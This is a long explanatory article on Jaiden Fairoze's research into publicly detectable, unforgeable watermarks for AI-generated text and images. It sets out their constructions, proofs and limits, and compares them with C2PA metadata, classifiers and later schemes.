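# Jaiden Fairoze on what watermarks can prove about the origin of AI-generated content

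## Fairoze's policy fellowship and the ways to trace AI-generated content

The provenance of a piece of content is where it came from and the evidence for that. Provenance is harder to establish now that software can write essays and make convincing photographs, and researchers have proposed several technical remedies. One is the watermark, a hidden signal that a company places in its AI model's output so that a detector can later recognise the source. Jaiden Fairoze, a cryptographer who did doctoral research at the University of California, Berkeley, has focused on whether someone with no special access can check a watermark and rely on the result.

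Fairoze worked on other areas of cryptography before watermarking. Fairoze's page on dblp, an index of computer science papers, lists work from 2020 to 2022 on secure messaging, including an analysis of the protocol behind the Signal app, and on ways to split secrets among many parties. Fairoze's first watermarking paper followed in 2023.

### The fellowship

In 2024–25 Fairoze was a fellow of Berkeley's AI Policy Hub, a programme that trains researchers to develop policy for AI. Two University of California bodies, the technology institute CITRIS and the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, launched it in 2022. Fairoze's class consisted of four doctoral students, a master's student and a law student, according to CITRIS's *AI Policy Hub welcomes new class of fellows*. The fellows spent a year on policy research and presented it at a symposium in Berkeley on 22 April 2025.

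CITRIS Policy Lab's *Berkeley AI Policy Symposium Showcases Next-Gen Research on Effective AI Governance* describes Fairoze's symposium talk as dealing with cryptographic methods for verifying the provenance of AI systems. The advance notice, CITRIS's *2025 UC Berkeley AI Policy Research Symposium*, lists "cryptography for AI auditing" as a topic without naming its speaker. Both phrases refer to systems, and the provenance of a system (such as which model is running or who trained it) differs from the provenance of a text or picture. The talk may have covered either. No recording, slides, policy brief or interview from the fellowship appears to be public, so the technical papers are the main record of Fairoze's views.

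Those papers are joint work, and three of them concern provenance. In *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models*, Fairoze, Garg and colleagues (2025) hid a digital signature in the wording of a model's output. In *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025) proved that a sturdier watermark for images can be built from three components, but found that one of the three is not yet good enough. Fairoze did that work as an intern at Google DeepMind. In *SoK*, Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024), a group of fourteen that included Fairoze, surveyed the field.

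### Guessing from style, and keeping a record

The easiest way to trace AI-generated content is to use a classifier, a program that distinguishes human work from machine work by its statistical features. The classifier is usually a second AI model. GPTZero is a well-known commercial example. Anyone can run a classifier on any text, whichever model may have produced it, without help from the company behind that model.

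In the text paper, Fairoze and colleagues object that the method depends on differences between human and machine writing that developers are working to erase by making their models' output more realistic. The fewer differences remain, the more often a classifier will flag people's own writing or miss machine text. Chakraborty and colleagues formalized this in 2023, showing that a classifier needs longer samples to tell the two apart as machine text approaches human quality. Other researchers have trained models to rewrite text so that it evades classifiers.

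Experience with detectors up to 2024 fits the objection. OpenAI withdrew its classifier because of low accuracy, as Zhao and colleagues recount, and GPTZero's makers warned against using its results to reprimand students. According to the survey, published error rates were one in a thousand or worse, measured on limited collections of text. A university that ran 50,000 honest essays through a detector with a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand would wrongly accuse about fifty students.

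The objection's prediction has not fully come true, though. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) still describes verbal habits that detection software can pick up, such as frequent use of the word "quietly". Companies tune chat models to be helpful rather than to pass for human writers, so a recognisable style can survive the tuning. The objection is still correct that such software comes with no guarantee, because testing it on last year's models reveals little about the errors it will make on next year's.

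A company could instead keep a copy of everything its models produce and look up any doubtful item. Zhao and colleagues see several obstacles. The copies would take substantial storage, and companies would have to coordinate because each firm's records cover only its own output. The records would also expose people's private exchanges with the models. Nobody can log the output of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Storing a short numerical fingerprint of each picture instead of the picture itself eases the privacy problem, and a good fingerprint also matches lightly edited copies. Services that search for known abuse images already use this technique.

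### Digital signatures and signed metadata

Signed metadata depends on the digital signature, a string that someone makes with a secret key and that anyone can check with the matching public key. A toy version of RSA, a widely used signature scheme from the 1970s, shows the idea. A town council publishes the numbers 3 and 33 as its public key and keeps the number 7 to itself. It wants to sign a notice, which it has encoded as the number 4. The council raises 4 to the seventh power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder:

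4⁷ = 16,384 = 33 × 496 + 16

The signature is 16. A resident who receives the notice and the signature cubes 16, divides by 33 and again keeps the remainder:

16³ = 4,096 = 33 × 124 + 4

The result, 4, matches the notice. If a prankster changes the notice to 5, the resident's calculation still gives 4 and the check fails. To sign the 5 properly, the prankster would need the council's secret number, 7. Anyone could work out that number when the numbers are this small, so real keys are hundreds of digits long, which is meant to make the calculation infeasible. Real signers also first reduce the document to a hash, a short string that changes if even one bit of the document changes.

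Suppose the council and the resident had instead shared a single secret key for both making and checking the mark. The resident could still check the notice, but could also have written and marked it, so a judge could not tell from the mark which of them had written it.

C2PA, the leading standard for signed metadata, comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, a group of companies and other organisations. It attaches a record called a manifest to a file, describing how the content was made, changed and distributed. The manifest contains a hash of the content and a signature, so the check fails if a forger alters the content or moves the manifest to another file. Camera makers and photo editors use the standard, and Anthropic attaches manifests to image files that its model Claude produces.

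The weakness is that anyone can strip the manifest from the picture, and it is often lost by accident. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists format conversion, re-saving and screenshots as causes. Fairoze and colleagues point out in the image paper that much of the web's existing infrastructure also cannot readily carry manifests. In early 2025 the C2PA group was considering a partial remedy called soft binding, which uses a watermark or fingerprint to find the lost manifest.

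### Watermarks

A watermark is part of the content, so it survives copying and pasting. Image watermarks change the picture in ways viewers do not notice, and the changes usually encode an identifier. In text, the signal has to go into the choice of words because there are no pixels to adjust.

Anthropic explains that its text watermark, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, changes how a language model chooses between likely words. The model writes roughly a word at a time. After "The weather today was cold and", either "overcast" or "grey" would fit, and the model normally uses a random number to pick one. With the watermark, it instead uses a calculation based on a secret key and the few preceding words. The text still looks normal to a reader, but someone with the key can repeat the calculation along the passage and estimate how likely it is that Claude chose the words, with more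 confidence for longer passages. The watermark can't influence the choice where only one word is right, as with the second word of the title *Principia Mathematica*.

### Four properties

*Public detectability* means that anyone can run the detector, because it contains no secret.

*Unforgeability* means that nobody without the secret key can make new content that the detector accepts. Cryptographers define it through a game in which an attacker receives the public key and genuine watermarked samples, and wins by producing content that the detector accepts and that isn't a copy of one of those samples. The scheme is unforgeable if every attacker with feasible computing power has only a negligible chance of winning.

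*Robustness* means that the watermark survives a stated set of changes to the content. In the image paper, Fairoze and colleagues require the watermark to survive only the ordinary degradation that pictures undergo online, not deliberate removal. A scheme can therefore meet that definition and still fail to protect the watermark from someone trying to remove it.

*Distortion-freeness* means that without the detection key, watermarked output cannot feasibly be told from ordinary output. Imagine a judge who sends prompts to a hidden machine, which is either the plain model or the watermarked one, and then answers "watermarked" or "plain". The definition puts a small bound, ε, on how much the judge's behaviour may differ between the two cases:

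|Pr[judge answers "watermarked", given the plain model] − Pr[judge answers "watermarked", given the watermarked model]| ≤ ε

In practice, this protects the quality of the text, because a program that could measure any harm the watermark did to the prose could serve as the judge and would break the bound. The guarantee does not extend to people who hold the detection key, which may be everyone in a publicly detectable scheme.

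Fairoze and colleagues describe signed metadata as unforgeable and publicly detectable, and watermarks and databases as robust. As of February 2025, they knew of no scheme that combined all three properties. In their paper on text, they add that a secret-key watermark by Christ, Gunn and Zamir comes with a proof that outsiders cannot plant the mark, although whoever runs the detector holds the key and could do so. A classifier needs no key, so its owner can publish it, but a person who happens to write like a model can trigger it. Distortion-freeness matters only for watermarks because the other methods don't change the words or pixels.

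| Approach | Public detectability | Unforgeability | Robustness | Distortion-freeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata (C2PA) | Yes | Yes | No | Content unchanged |
| Secret-key watermark | No | Some schemes, against outsiders only | Yes, for a stated set of changes | Some schemes |
| Database of past outputs | No, the keeper answers queries | No | Yes, with fingerprints | Content unchanged |
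| Style classifier | Possible | No | No guarantee | Content unchanged |

### Why anyone should be able to run the detector

All the industry watermarks that Fairoze's team knew of in early 2025 limited detection to trusted users. Anthropic's text watermark still worked that way in December 2026. Regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and some other organisations could apply for access to the detector, but anyone could use a free tool to check a file for Claude's C2PA credentials.

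In the text paper, Fairoze and colleagues give two reasons why restricted detection falls short. The first is privacy, since a person who wants to know whether an AI model wrote a summary of their medical record may not want to send the summary to a company. The second is conflict of interest. If someone sues a company over an offensive text that its model allegedly produced, and only the company can test for the watermark, the court has to rely on the defendant for the evidence.

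A neutral laboratory could hold a copy of the key, which would help the court. But the patient would still have to send the summary to somebody, and the laboratory would be able to forge watermarks. Anthropic's arrangement gives approved outsiders results without giving them the key. That limits how many people could forge watermarks, but the outsiders have to trust the company to compute the results correctly.

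Publishing the secret key would let everyone run the detector, but it would also ruin the watermark, because the same key both makes the mark and checks it. Anyone could then put the mark on any text, including text that no AI model had touched. Fairoze and colleagues describe an attacker who produces so much of this text that nobody can depend on a positive result. A company could no longer prove that a text came from its model. It also couldn't answer a false accusation by showing that the text lacks its mark, since the accuser could have added one. That defence is fragile even while the key stays secret, because heavy editing can destroy a watermark, so an unmarked text may still have come from the model.

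A public detector helps people who want to remove a watermark, because they can study how it works and test edits until it no longer detects the watermark. Every part of the detector therefore has to withstand attackers who know everything except the secret key. Digital signatures can't be forged by such attackers, because the public key doesn't help them sign anything. However, a signature is normally sent alongside a document, while a watermark has to embed it in the text.

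## A text watermark built from a digital signature

Fairoze's text watermark hides the signature in the hashes of short blocks of text. Nobody can predict a block's hash without computing it, so the language model writes several versions of a block until one has the right hash. The signature is 328 bits long in the version Fairoze and colleagues tested. *IACR Communications in Cryptology* accepted their paper in December 2024.

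### How the text carries the signature

The company first generates a secret key, a public key and a random string. It publishes the public key and the random string. The random string goes into every hash, so people who don't have it can't compute the hashes. To place one signature in a text, the company's software and the model then work through four steps:

1. The model writes an opening block in the usual way.
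2. The software hashes the opening block and signs the hash with the secret key.
3. The software adds redundancy to the signature with an error-correcting code, which allows the detector to repair a few wrong bits later. It then masks the result with a second hash of the opening block, by flipping every bit that lines up with a 1 in that hash.
4. The model writes another block and the software hashes it. If the hash equals the first masked bit, the block stays in the text. Otherwise the model writes a replacement. They repeat this for each remaining bit.

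(The caption of the paper's diagram swaps the two hashes of the opening block, but the formula and the pseudocode both sign the first one.)

Suppose blocks are 16 characters long and the next masked bit is 1. The model drafts "the match ended ", which hashes to 0, so the software discards it. The next draft, "the home side wo", hashes to 1, so the software keeps it and the model continues from there. Either draft would have been normal output for the model.

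The detector reverses these steps without needing the secret key. It hashes each block to recover the masked bits, removes the mask with the second hash of the opening block, repairs any errors and checks the signature with the public key. Because the start of a signed passage is unknown, the detector tries every starting position.

The mask protects the quality of the text. A coded signature contains patterns, and forcing the text to follow them would distort it slightly. After masking, the bits look like fair coin tosses to anyone without the public random string. If half of the model's likely blocks hash to 0 and half to 1, writing each block to match a coin toss produces the same mix of blocks as writing freely.

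### Predictable text

That even split requires the model to have enough plausible ways to continue. Cryptographers measure this with min-entropy, which depends on the probability of the single most likely outcome:

min-entropy = −log₂(probability of the most likely outcome)

If the most likely next block has a probability of 1 in 1,024, the min-entropy is 10 bits. The proof of distortion-freeness assumes that every block has at least α bits of min-entropy. The probability that a block hashes to 1 then differs from one half by less than ½ · √α · 2^(−α/2), except in cases that become exponentially rarer as α grows. For α = 20, this bound is about 0.2 percentage points.

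This assumption often fails in real text. Fairoze and colleagues use an example from earlier work on hidden messages, in which "Rex" almost certainly follows "The largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period was the Tyrannosaurus". If "Rex" hashes to 0 and the signature bit to be embedded is 1, the model will keep writing "Rex" and the software will keep rejecting it.

The error-correcting code solves this. After a set number of attempts, the software accepts the closest block it has found and leaves a wrong bit for the detector to repair. The tests allowed up to two such errors, which lengthened the string from 328 to 360 bits. A text with more than two predictable passages is still a problem. Longer blocks are less often predictable, but they make the signature take up more text.

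### The cost of a signature

The software can make each block carry more than one bit. A block that carries β bits has to match all of them at once, which takes 2^β attempts on average. With λ bits to embed and blocks of ℓ characters, the model has to write about this many characters, including the discarded ones:

2^β · (λ/β) · ℓ

The table applies the formula to a 328-bit signature. The last column leaves out the opening block.

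| Block length ℓ | Bits per block β | Characters written | Characters kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 2 × 328 × 16 = 10,496 | 5,248 |
| 16 | 2 | 4 × 164 × 16 = 10,496 | 2,624 |
| 16 | 4 | 16 × 82 × 16 = 20,992 | 1,312 |
| 32 | 2 | 4 × 164 × 32 = 20,992 | 5,248 |

Going from one bit per block to two therefore halves the length of the signed passage without requiring more computation. With more than two bits per block, the passage gets shorter still, but the computation needed grows quickly.

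In the team's tests, a signature took up about 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) with 16-character blocks and about 2,000 with 32-character blocks. The formula gives much lower figures for two bits per block, assuming a token averages four or five characters. A thousand tokens is roughly 750 English words, so most emails and many chatbot answers are too short to carry a signature.

The tests used small models from 2022 and 2023. To check quality, the team had Mistral 7B continue news articles and asked GPT-4 Turbo to score 250 completions per setting from 0 to 100. Every method, including ordinary unwatermarked generation, had mean scores between 27 and 40, and none clearly did better. This is fairly weak evidence that the watermark is distortion-free, because the scores varied so much that a small loss of quality could have gone unnoticed. The proof is stronger evidence wherever its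 min-entropy assumption holds.

Detection took about 0.01 seconds, compared with 10 to 10,000 seconds for the secret-key scheme of Christ, Gunn and Zamir. But the test program was given the signature's starting position, and a detector that has to search for it takes time proportional to the text's length. In speed tests on another model, OPT 2.7B, allowing two errors greatly shortened the runs that had got stuck on predictable passages.

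### What a positive result proves

A positive result shows that the holder of the secret key signed the opening block. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an outsider could write a text that the detector accepts but that shares no block-length stretch with any genuine output. The detector would have found an opening block in that text with a valid signature. Since the company never signed that block, the outsider would have forged an ordinary digital signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. False alarms on human writing should also never happen in practice, because the writer would have to produce a valid signature by accident.

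The signature shows which key signed a text, not which model wrote it. Fairoze and colleagues note that an outside party could add its own watermark to text from another company's model if that company's interface listed the most likely next words. The scheme protects a company from being framed by outsiders, but the company holds the key, so it can still mark a text that its model did not write or leave the mark out of one that it did.

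The proof also covers less of the text than Fairoze and colleagues suggest when they explain their definition of unforgeability. They write that a forgery must contain "an overwhelming portion of tokens" from genuine watermarked text, but their main theorem guarantees only that it shares one stretch of length ℓ with a genuine output. In the tests, ℓ was 16 or 32 characters. With 16-character blocks and one bit per block, a 16-character stretch is about 0.3% of the signed passage. The later blocks carry the signature, which does not cover their content. Fairoze and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that a forger could exploit this. Each hash in the scheme depends on the earlier blocks to make such forgeries harder, but the theorem does not rule them out.

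If the detector accepts a page in the lawsuit over an offensive text, the court knows that the company's key signed a few words at the start of some passage on it, but the offensive sentence may be elsewhere on the page.

Fairoze and colleagues respond that a company can set the required overlap to whatever length it wants. A company could, for example, sign an opening block of several paragraphs, which would add little computation because the model writes that block freely. But the detector works only if every character of the signed block is intact, so a longer block is easier to damage by accident.

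Even a signature that covered the whole text would not settle what it means for a text to come from a model. Song and Shahabi (2025), in *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models*, address this by imagining a complete ledger of every prompt and response. A watermark detector should give the same answers as a stated rule applied to that ledger. The rule can't simply count everything in the ledger as the company's, because a user can tell a model to copy a page of *The Hobbit*, which puts the page in the ledger even though the model didn't compose it.

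Song and Shahabi therefore require the rule to reject any text that someone could have chosen in advance. In practice, the rule must exclude passages the model was very likely to produce given the prompt. They describe a signature watermark that signs a block only if the model had enough freedom in writing it. Fairoze's algorithm relies on the opening block having enough min-entropy but doesn't check, so it would sign one the user had dictated.

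### Paraphrase

The scheme guarantees detection only if a passage twice as long as a signed unit survives word for word, because a shorter one might not contain a complete unit. With 16-character blocks, that is about 2,000 tokens. A shorter excerpt works if it happens to include a complete unit.

Paraphrasing removes the mark because it changes the hashes. If someone rewords the opening block, the signature no longer matches it. Rewording a later block changes that block's hash and every hash after it, because each hash depends on the earlier blocks too. For example, if a signature is spread over 360 blocks with one bit in each, an edit to the tenth block makes 351 bits random, and about 175 of them will be wrong. The error-correcting code used in the tests was meant to handle words like "Rex" and could repair only two wrong bits.

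Fairoze and colleagues accept that an adversary who can edit freely can easily remove the watermark. In an appendix, they propose adding redundancy to the opening block as well as to the signature. They argue that a code that tolerates 10% errors would let the watermark survive the replacement of 10% of the words. This conflicts with the linking of the hashes, because the links let one early replacement corrupt far more than 10% of the bits. Unlinking the hashes would make the watermark more robust but would also remove the obstacle to forgery. Insertions and deletions are even harder to handle because the codes that correct them are less efficient.

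### Whether any watermark can resist removal

Other watermarks survive more editing than this one, but there may be a limit to how much any watermark can survive. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call a watermark strong if an attacker with realistic computing power cannot remove it without substantially lowering the quality of the content. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible under two assumptions, even when the detection key is secret.

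The first assumption is that the attacker can tell whether an altered response is as good as the original. The second is that the attacker can make small random changes that often preserve quality, and that enough of these changes will produce, in a reasonable time, a roughly random pick from all the good responses. The attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning. A student who wants to hide the origin of an essay needs only some essay that would get the same grade. Most good essays must be unmarked, or the detector would keep flagging innocent people's work, so a random good essay is very likely to be unmarked.

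Zhang and colleagues expected both assumptions to become easier to meet as models improve, since a model that can write a good answer can usually recognise one. They tested the idea on three secret-key text watermarks. In each case, the average detection score fell below the usual threshold, and GPT-4 judged the loss of quality slight.

In *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025), Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues challenged both assumptions with experiments on three text watermarks. They altered texts in up to a thousand steps, then asked language models which of two originals each text had come from. The models chose correctly in all 4,555 tests, so the altered texts were far from a random sample of good responses. The best automatic judge of quality was only about 77% accurate against human judgements. The attacks removed the watermark 26% of the time, but only about 10% of the time once human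 reviewers excluded texts that had become worse.

These results weaken the claim that the theorem's assumptions already hold, but they don't show that watermarks are safe. A text can stop triggering the detector long before it loses all resemblance to the original. The finding about quality judges dates from early 2025 and may not hold for newer, better models. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?* (October 2026), Milis, Sander and colleagues found that ordinary rephrasing by a small language model removed four versions of statistical watermarks in 70% to 95% of cases. They measured the damage to the text with an automatic similarity score rather than human readers, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the 10%.

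Fairoze and colleagues point out that the impossibility theorem does not apply to their scheme, which they never claimed was strong. But much lighter editing than the theorem covers is enough to defeat the scheme. Zhang and colleagues still see uses for weak watermarks, such as keeping AI-generated text out of training data, tracing exact copies and making cheating on assignments less convenient.

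### Public text detection since 2025

Later researchers have tried to make signature watermarks more robust. This is difficult because any altered document counts as a forgery under a normal signature, but a robust watermark has to accept light alterations. Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026), in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, resolve this conflict by redefining a forgery as a text that the detector accepts although it is far from everything the model has written.

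Their construction replaces the ordinary hash with a property-preserving hash. Anyone can compare two such hashes to learn whether their texts differ in only a few places. The software signs each block's hash and hides the hash and signature in the next block. The detector recovers both, checks the signature and tests whether the preceding block is close to the one the company signed.

This closes most of the gap in Fairoze's theorem. If the detector accepts a sufficiently long text, every block except the last must closely resemble the corresponding block in a continuous run of genuine output. Lin and colleagues also describe a version that recovers the original wording. A teacher could use it to see which AI-generated passage a student had adapted and judge whether that use was permitted.

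The construction is theoretical so far, and it handles only substitutions, because an inserted or deleted word shifts the rest of the text out of line with the blocks. The public version uses Fairoze's scheme to carry the hidden bits. The share of changes this version can tolerate shrinks towards zero as the blocks get longer, while the secret-key version can tolerate a fixed share.

Milis and colleagues, who work at Meta and the University of Maryland, concluded that no cryptographic scheme was yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at the same time, and looked for a compromise based on statistical watermarks. Their model uses two keys and picks one of them at random for each token. The company keeps one key secret and publishes the other, so that anyone can test for half of the signal. Someone who uses the public key to tamper with a text changes mainly the public half, and the company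 can detect the imbalance.

They also measured how much a public detector helps attackers. When it revealed a score for every token, forgery succeeded in up to 79% of cases. When it gave only a yes or no, forgery almost never worked, and removal became only moderately easier than it was without a detector. With the two-key design, the company's private check caught most forgeries by attackers who did not expect it. Attackers who planned for the check did better, and in the worst case about 45% of their forgeries passed.

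The design has no proof of unforgeability, because its security depends on keeping the second key secret. Anyone can run the first test at home, which solves the privacy problem of the patient with the medical summary. But forged text can pass that test, and only the company can run the test that exposes a forgery, so a court would again have to rely on the defendant for the evidence.

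## An image watermark that anyone could check

A picture has much more room for a signature than an email. A 1,000 by 1,000 pixel photo contains three million colour values, and most of them can change slightly without anyone noticing. But people often crop, compress and resize pictures, so a hidden signature has to survive more alteration than Fairoze's text watermark can.

During the internship at Google DeepMind, Fairoze worked with three researchers there and Somesh Jha of the University of Wisconsin–Madison to study whether one image watermark could be robust, unforgeable and publicly detectable. They presented the results in 2025 at AISTATS, a machine learning conference. Their design would also suit audio and video.

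### A signature in the lowest bits

Fairoze and colleagues start with a simple scheme that is unforgeable and publicly detectable but fragile. An image file describes each pixel with three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Nobody can see whether a number is odd or even, so each number can carry one bit of a signature, with even for 0 and odd for 1.

The signature must not depend on the bits it overwrites, so the software halves every number and rounds down before it signs. If a red value is 201 and the next signature bit is 0, the software changes 201 to 200. Both give 100 when halved and rounded down, so the signed data stay the same. A 512-bit signature fits into 171 pixels.

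To check a picture, anyone can halve the numbers again, read the signature from the odd and even values, and verify it with the public key. A forger can't move the signature to a different picture unless that picture has the same halved values. Two such pictures differ by at most 1 in each number, so they look identical.

Saving the picture as a JPEG destroys the watermark because compression shifts many values by more than 1. If 201 becomes 198, the halved value changes from 100 to 99 and the signature no longer matches. The watermark is therefore about as fragile as C2PA metadata, except that stripping the file's metadata doesn't remove the watermark.

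### Signing a description of the picture

To survive ordinary edits, a signature has to cover something those edits barely change. Fairoze and colleagues use a robust embedding, a short numerical description, computed by a neural network, that should stay nearly the same when someone edits the image lightly. They hide data in the picture with a post-hoc watermark, which software adds to a finished image. TrustMark is a publicly available example.

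The company marks a picture in three steps:

1. The software computes the picture's embedding.
2. It signs the embedding with the secret key.
3. It hides the embedding and the signature in the picture.

The detector extracts the hidden data and verifies the signature with the public key. It then computes a new embedding of the picture and compares it with the hidden one. It accepts the picture only if the signature is valid and the two embeddings are similar.

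The detector can't simply verify the signature against the fresh embedding, because an ordinary signature check fails if a single bit is different. Hiding the data changes the picture a little, and so does later compression, so the fresh embedding is close to the signed one but not identical.

Suppose a company's model makes a picture of a lighthouse, and a forger wants to pass off a picture of a burning warehouse as the company's. The forger can copy the hidden data from the lighthouse picture into the warehouse picture. The signature is still valid, but the detector rejects the picture because the embedding it computes describes a warehouse and the hidden one describes a lighthouse. If the forger hides an embedding of the warehouse instead, the embeddings match, but the detector still rejects the picture because the company never signed that embedding.

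### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem applies when two conditions hold. The post-hoc watermark must have room for both the signature and the embedding:

capacity ≥ signature length + embedding length

The embedding must also tolerate the small changes that the software makes when it hides the data. Fairoze and colleagues prove that the combined watermark is then publicly detectable and unforgeable, and that it survives every kind of edit that both the embedding and the post-hoc watermark survive. The failure rates add up. If the embedding fails on 1% of edited pictures and the post-hoc watermark on 2%, the detector misses at most about 3%. (The proof treats hiding the data and editing the picture as separate changes. A real picture undergoes both, so the embedding has to tolerate the combination.)

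The proof of unforgeability follows the lighthouse example. Suppose the detector accepts a picture that isn't an edited copy of anything the company marked. If the company never signed the embedding hidden in it, the forger has forged a digital signature. If the company did sign that embedding, it did so for another picture, and the forger has found a collision, meaning two different pictures that the embedding model treats as similar. A forger therefore has to break either the signature scheme or the embedding. Reading or writing hidden data doesn't help with either, so the post-hoc watermark doesn't need to be secret.

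A positive result means the picture resembles one that the key holder signed. How close the resemblance must be depends on the embedding. An embedding that is unaffected by cropping and colour changes may also be unaffected by a small edit that matters, such as a different number on a licence plate.

### Fitting the data into the picture

Digital signatures are the most dependable of the three components, but they are long. At the usual security level, where the best known attack takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, an RSA signature has at least 3,072 bits and an ECDSA signature has 512. BLS signatures rely on stronger assumptions but need only 384 bits on the scheme's most widely used curve. Fairoze and colleagues think a weaker, shorter signature would be acceptable, since it would still be much harder to break than the embedding.

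TrustMark can carry about 200 bits before errors become a serious problem, so even the BLS signature is nearly twice too long. The embedding takes up far more space. The smallest embedding from SSCD, a model that Meta's Llama team has used to find duplicate images, consists of 512 numbers. With each number rounded to 8 bits, the total is:

384 + 512 × 8 = 4,480 bits

That is more than 22 times what TrustMark can hold. DINOv2, the best model in the team's tests, produces at least 197,376 numbers per image. At 8 bits each, these numbers take up about as much space as an uncompressed 256 by 256 pixel colour image.

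Fairoze and colleagues suggest storing the signature and the embedding in a database and hiding only a reference number in the picture. This doesn't make forgery easier, because the detector still checks the signature. But nobody can check a picture while the database is offline. If the company runs the database, it can also delete a record that would count against it.

Fairoze and colleagues expected capacity to grow enough that it would not prevent deployment, and later work supports them. In *We Can Hide More Bits* (2025), Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues trained a watermark called Chunky Seal that carries 1,024 bits with image quality and robustness similar to those of its 256-bit predecessor. They also calculated that the theoretical limits are orders of magnitude higher. Chunky Seal could hold a BLS signature and leave 640 bits for an embedding. That is too few for SSCD's 4,096-bit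 embedding, but it could be enough for a compact perceptual hash, an embedding reduced to a short string of bits.

DeepMind has shown interest in this use. Three of Fairoze's co-authors also worked on *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), which describes the watermark that Google had by then put on more than ten billion images and video frames. The version offered to partners carries 136 bits. *SynthID-Image* lists larger payloads as future work, partly so that signatures can make the watermark publicly detectable.

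### How easily an attacker can fool an embedding

Fairoze and colleagues found that one component, the embedding, is not yet good enough. They tested ten families of image models on Copydays, a collection of photos with heavily altered copies. They paired each original with one of its copies and with an unrelated picture, and measured each pair's similarity according to the model.

They scored the models by ROC AUC, which in this test is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen matching pair as more similar than a randomly chosen unrelated pair. A perfect model scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. The best version of DINOv2 scored 0.990 and the best version of SSCD 0.986, so both are good at recognising altered copies when nobody is trying to fool them.

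The team then used a standard method that slightly adjusts a picture to mislead a model whose parameters the attacker knows. Anyone could do the same to a public detector. When the attack could change each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255, the best SSCD model's score fell to 0.057, meaning it rated the unrelated pair as more similar about 94% of the time.

This figure combines two effects of the attack, which made copies look different from their originals and unrelated pictures look alike. A forger needs only the second effect, so the figure does not show how often a forgery would succeed. However, the attack was basic, and Fairoze and colleagues expect attacks tailored to a particular model to do more damage.

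Apple's NeuralHash gives more direct evidence about forgery. Apple introduced this perceptual hash in 2021 to find known child abuse images without revealing people's pictures to its servers. The model ran on users' devices, so outsiders could study it. As Fairoze and colleagues recount, researchers soon showed that they could alter almost any picture to give it a hash close to that of a completely different picture. A public watermark detector would also let outsiders study its embedding model.

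Fairoze and colleagues hope that better models will solve the problem. They suggest that a model whose perception is closer to people's may be harder to fool with changes that people can't see. Models that scored higher on unaltered pairs also tended to resist the attack slightly better, although Fairoze and colleagues call the correlation weak. DINOv2 was noticeably more resistant than the others, but they used the same attack on every model, so some of its advantage might disappear under an attack designed for it.

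### Embeddings and image watermarks since 2025

Newer tests give little sign that embeddings have become resistant to attack on their own. In *Double Down on Defense*, Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026) altered pictures to try to stop them from matching under eight perceptual hashes, including NeuralHash, SSCD and DINOHash, whose developers had tried to make it resist attack. The attacks succeeded 94% to 100% of the time when the attacker had full knowledge of the hash, but only 21% of the time on average when the attacker could not see inside the model. This difference helps explain why companies keep their detectors private.

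Sun and colleagues added a defence that reduced the average success rate of the full-knowledge attacks from 98.6% to 11.8%. It adjusts each picture before publication, and later compares many noisy versions of the original and the suspect copy and takes a majority vote. But with SSCD, the defence also raised the share of ordinarily edited copies that the hash failed to recognise from 0.5% to 23.6%. Fairoze's detector could not use the defence unchanged, because the detector has only the original's embedding and not the original picture.

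More importantly, these attacks hide a match, while a forger needs to create a false one, and Sun and colleagues left attacks that do so to future work. With the defence, no attack on one of their eight hashes succeeded, but that hash also matched every pair of unrelated pictures in the test, so a forger would not have needed to attack it.

Other researchers have built image watermarks that resist forgery, but these rely on secrets that a public detector would have to reveal. *MetaSeal* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to Fairoze's design, but it uses a caption written by an AI model instead of an embedding. The software signs the caption and hides both in the picture as a faint QR code. Anyone who extracts the code can check the signature with a public key.

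However, Zhou and colleagues assume that attackers don't have the parameters of the network that hides and extracts the code. The same network does both jobs, so publishing the extractor would also give forgers the tool for inserting codes. They could then copy a genuine code into any picture that fits the caption, and many pictures fit a short caption. MetaSeal also tolerates only light JPEG compression and fails if someone brightens the picture by much more than 10%.

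*README* (2025) describes a similar system that signs a perceptual hash. It fits long signatures by dividing the picture into patches and hiding 64 bits in each, so a 2,048-bit signature needs 32 patches. Its protection against impersonation likewise depends on keeping the embedding network private.

The strongest results against forgery come from a watermark with a fully private detector. In *Reject and Report*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) watermark images from diffusion models, which generate each image from a grid of random numbers. Existing watermarks hide a signal in the plus and minus signs of those numbers. Their system, Tripwire-WM, also hides a short description of the image in the numbers' sizes. If a forger transfers the watermark to another image, the description no longer fits, and the detector reports a forgery instead of just finding no valid watermark.

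In tests on one image collection, Tripwire-WM accepted none of the forgeries that copied a watermark onto an existing picture and at most 1.8% of those that generated a new one. An earlier system, SemBind, accepted up to 55% of the first kind and up to 46% of the second. But Wang and colleagues keep both the watermark key and the embedding model, the network that describes the picture, secret. They acknowledge that the secrecy of the model, unlike that of the key, has no cryptographic guarantee. Hiding the model lets Tripwire-WM avoid the weakness that Fairoze and colleagues found, but a public detector can't keep its model secret.

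### Accidental loss and deliberate removal

Even with a perfect embedding, the theorem would cover only the edits that the components are built to survive, such as compression and resizing. Someone who wants to remove the watermark can try other edits, using the public detector as a guide. Gowal and colleagues consider removal particularly easy when a watermark's encoder or decoder is public.

Zhou and colleagues argue that losing a watermark matters less than forgery, because a picture without its watermark merely has no known source, while a forged watermark can get an innocent company blamed. That is reasonable for a company protecting its reputation, but it doesn't help a newspaper that wants to know whether an unmarked photo came from an AI model.

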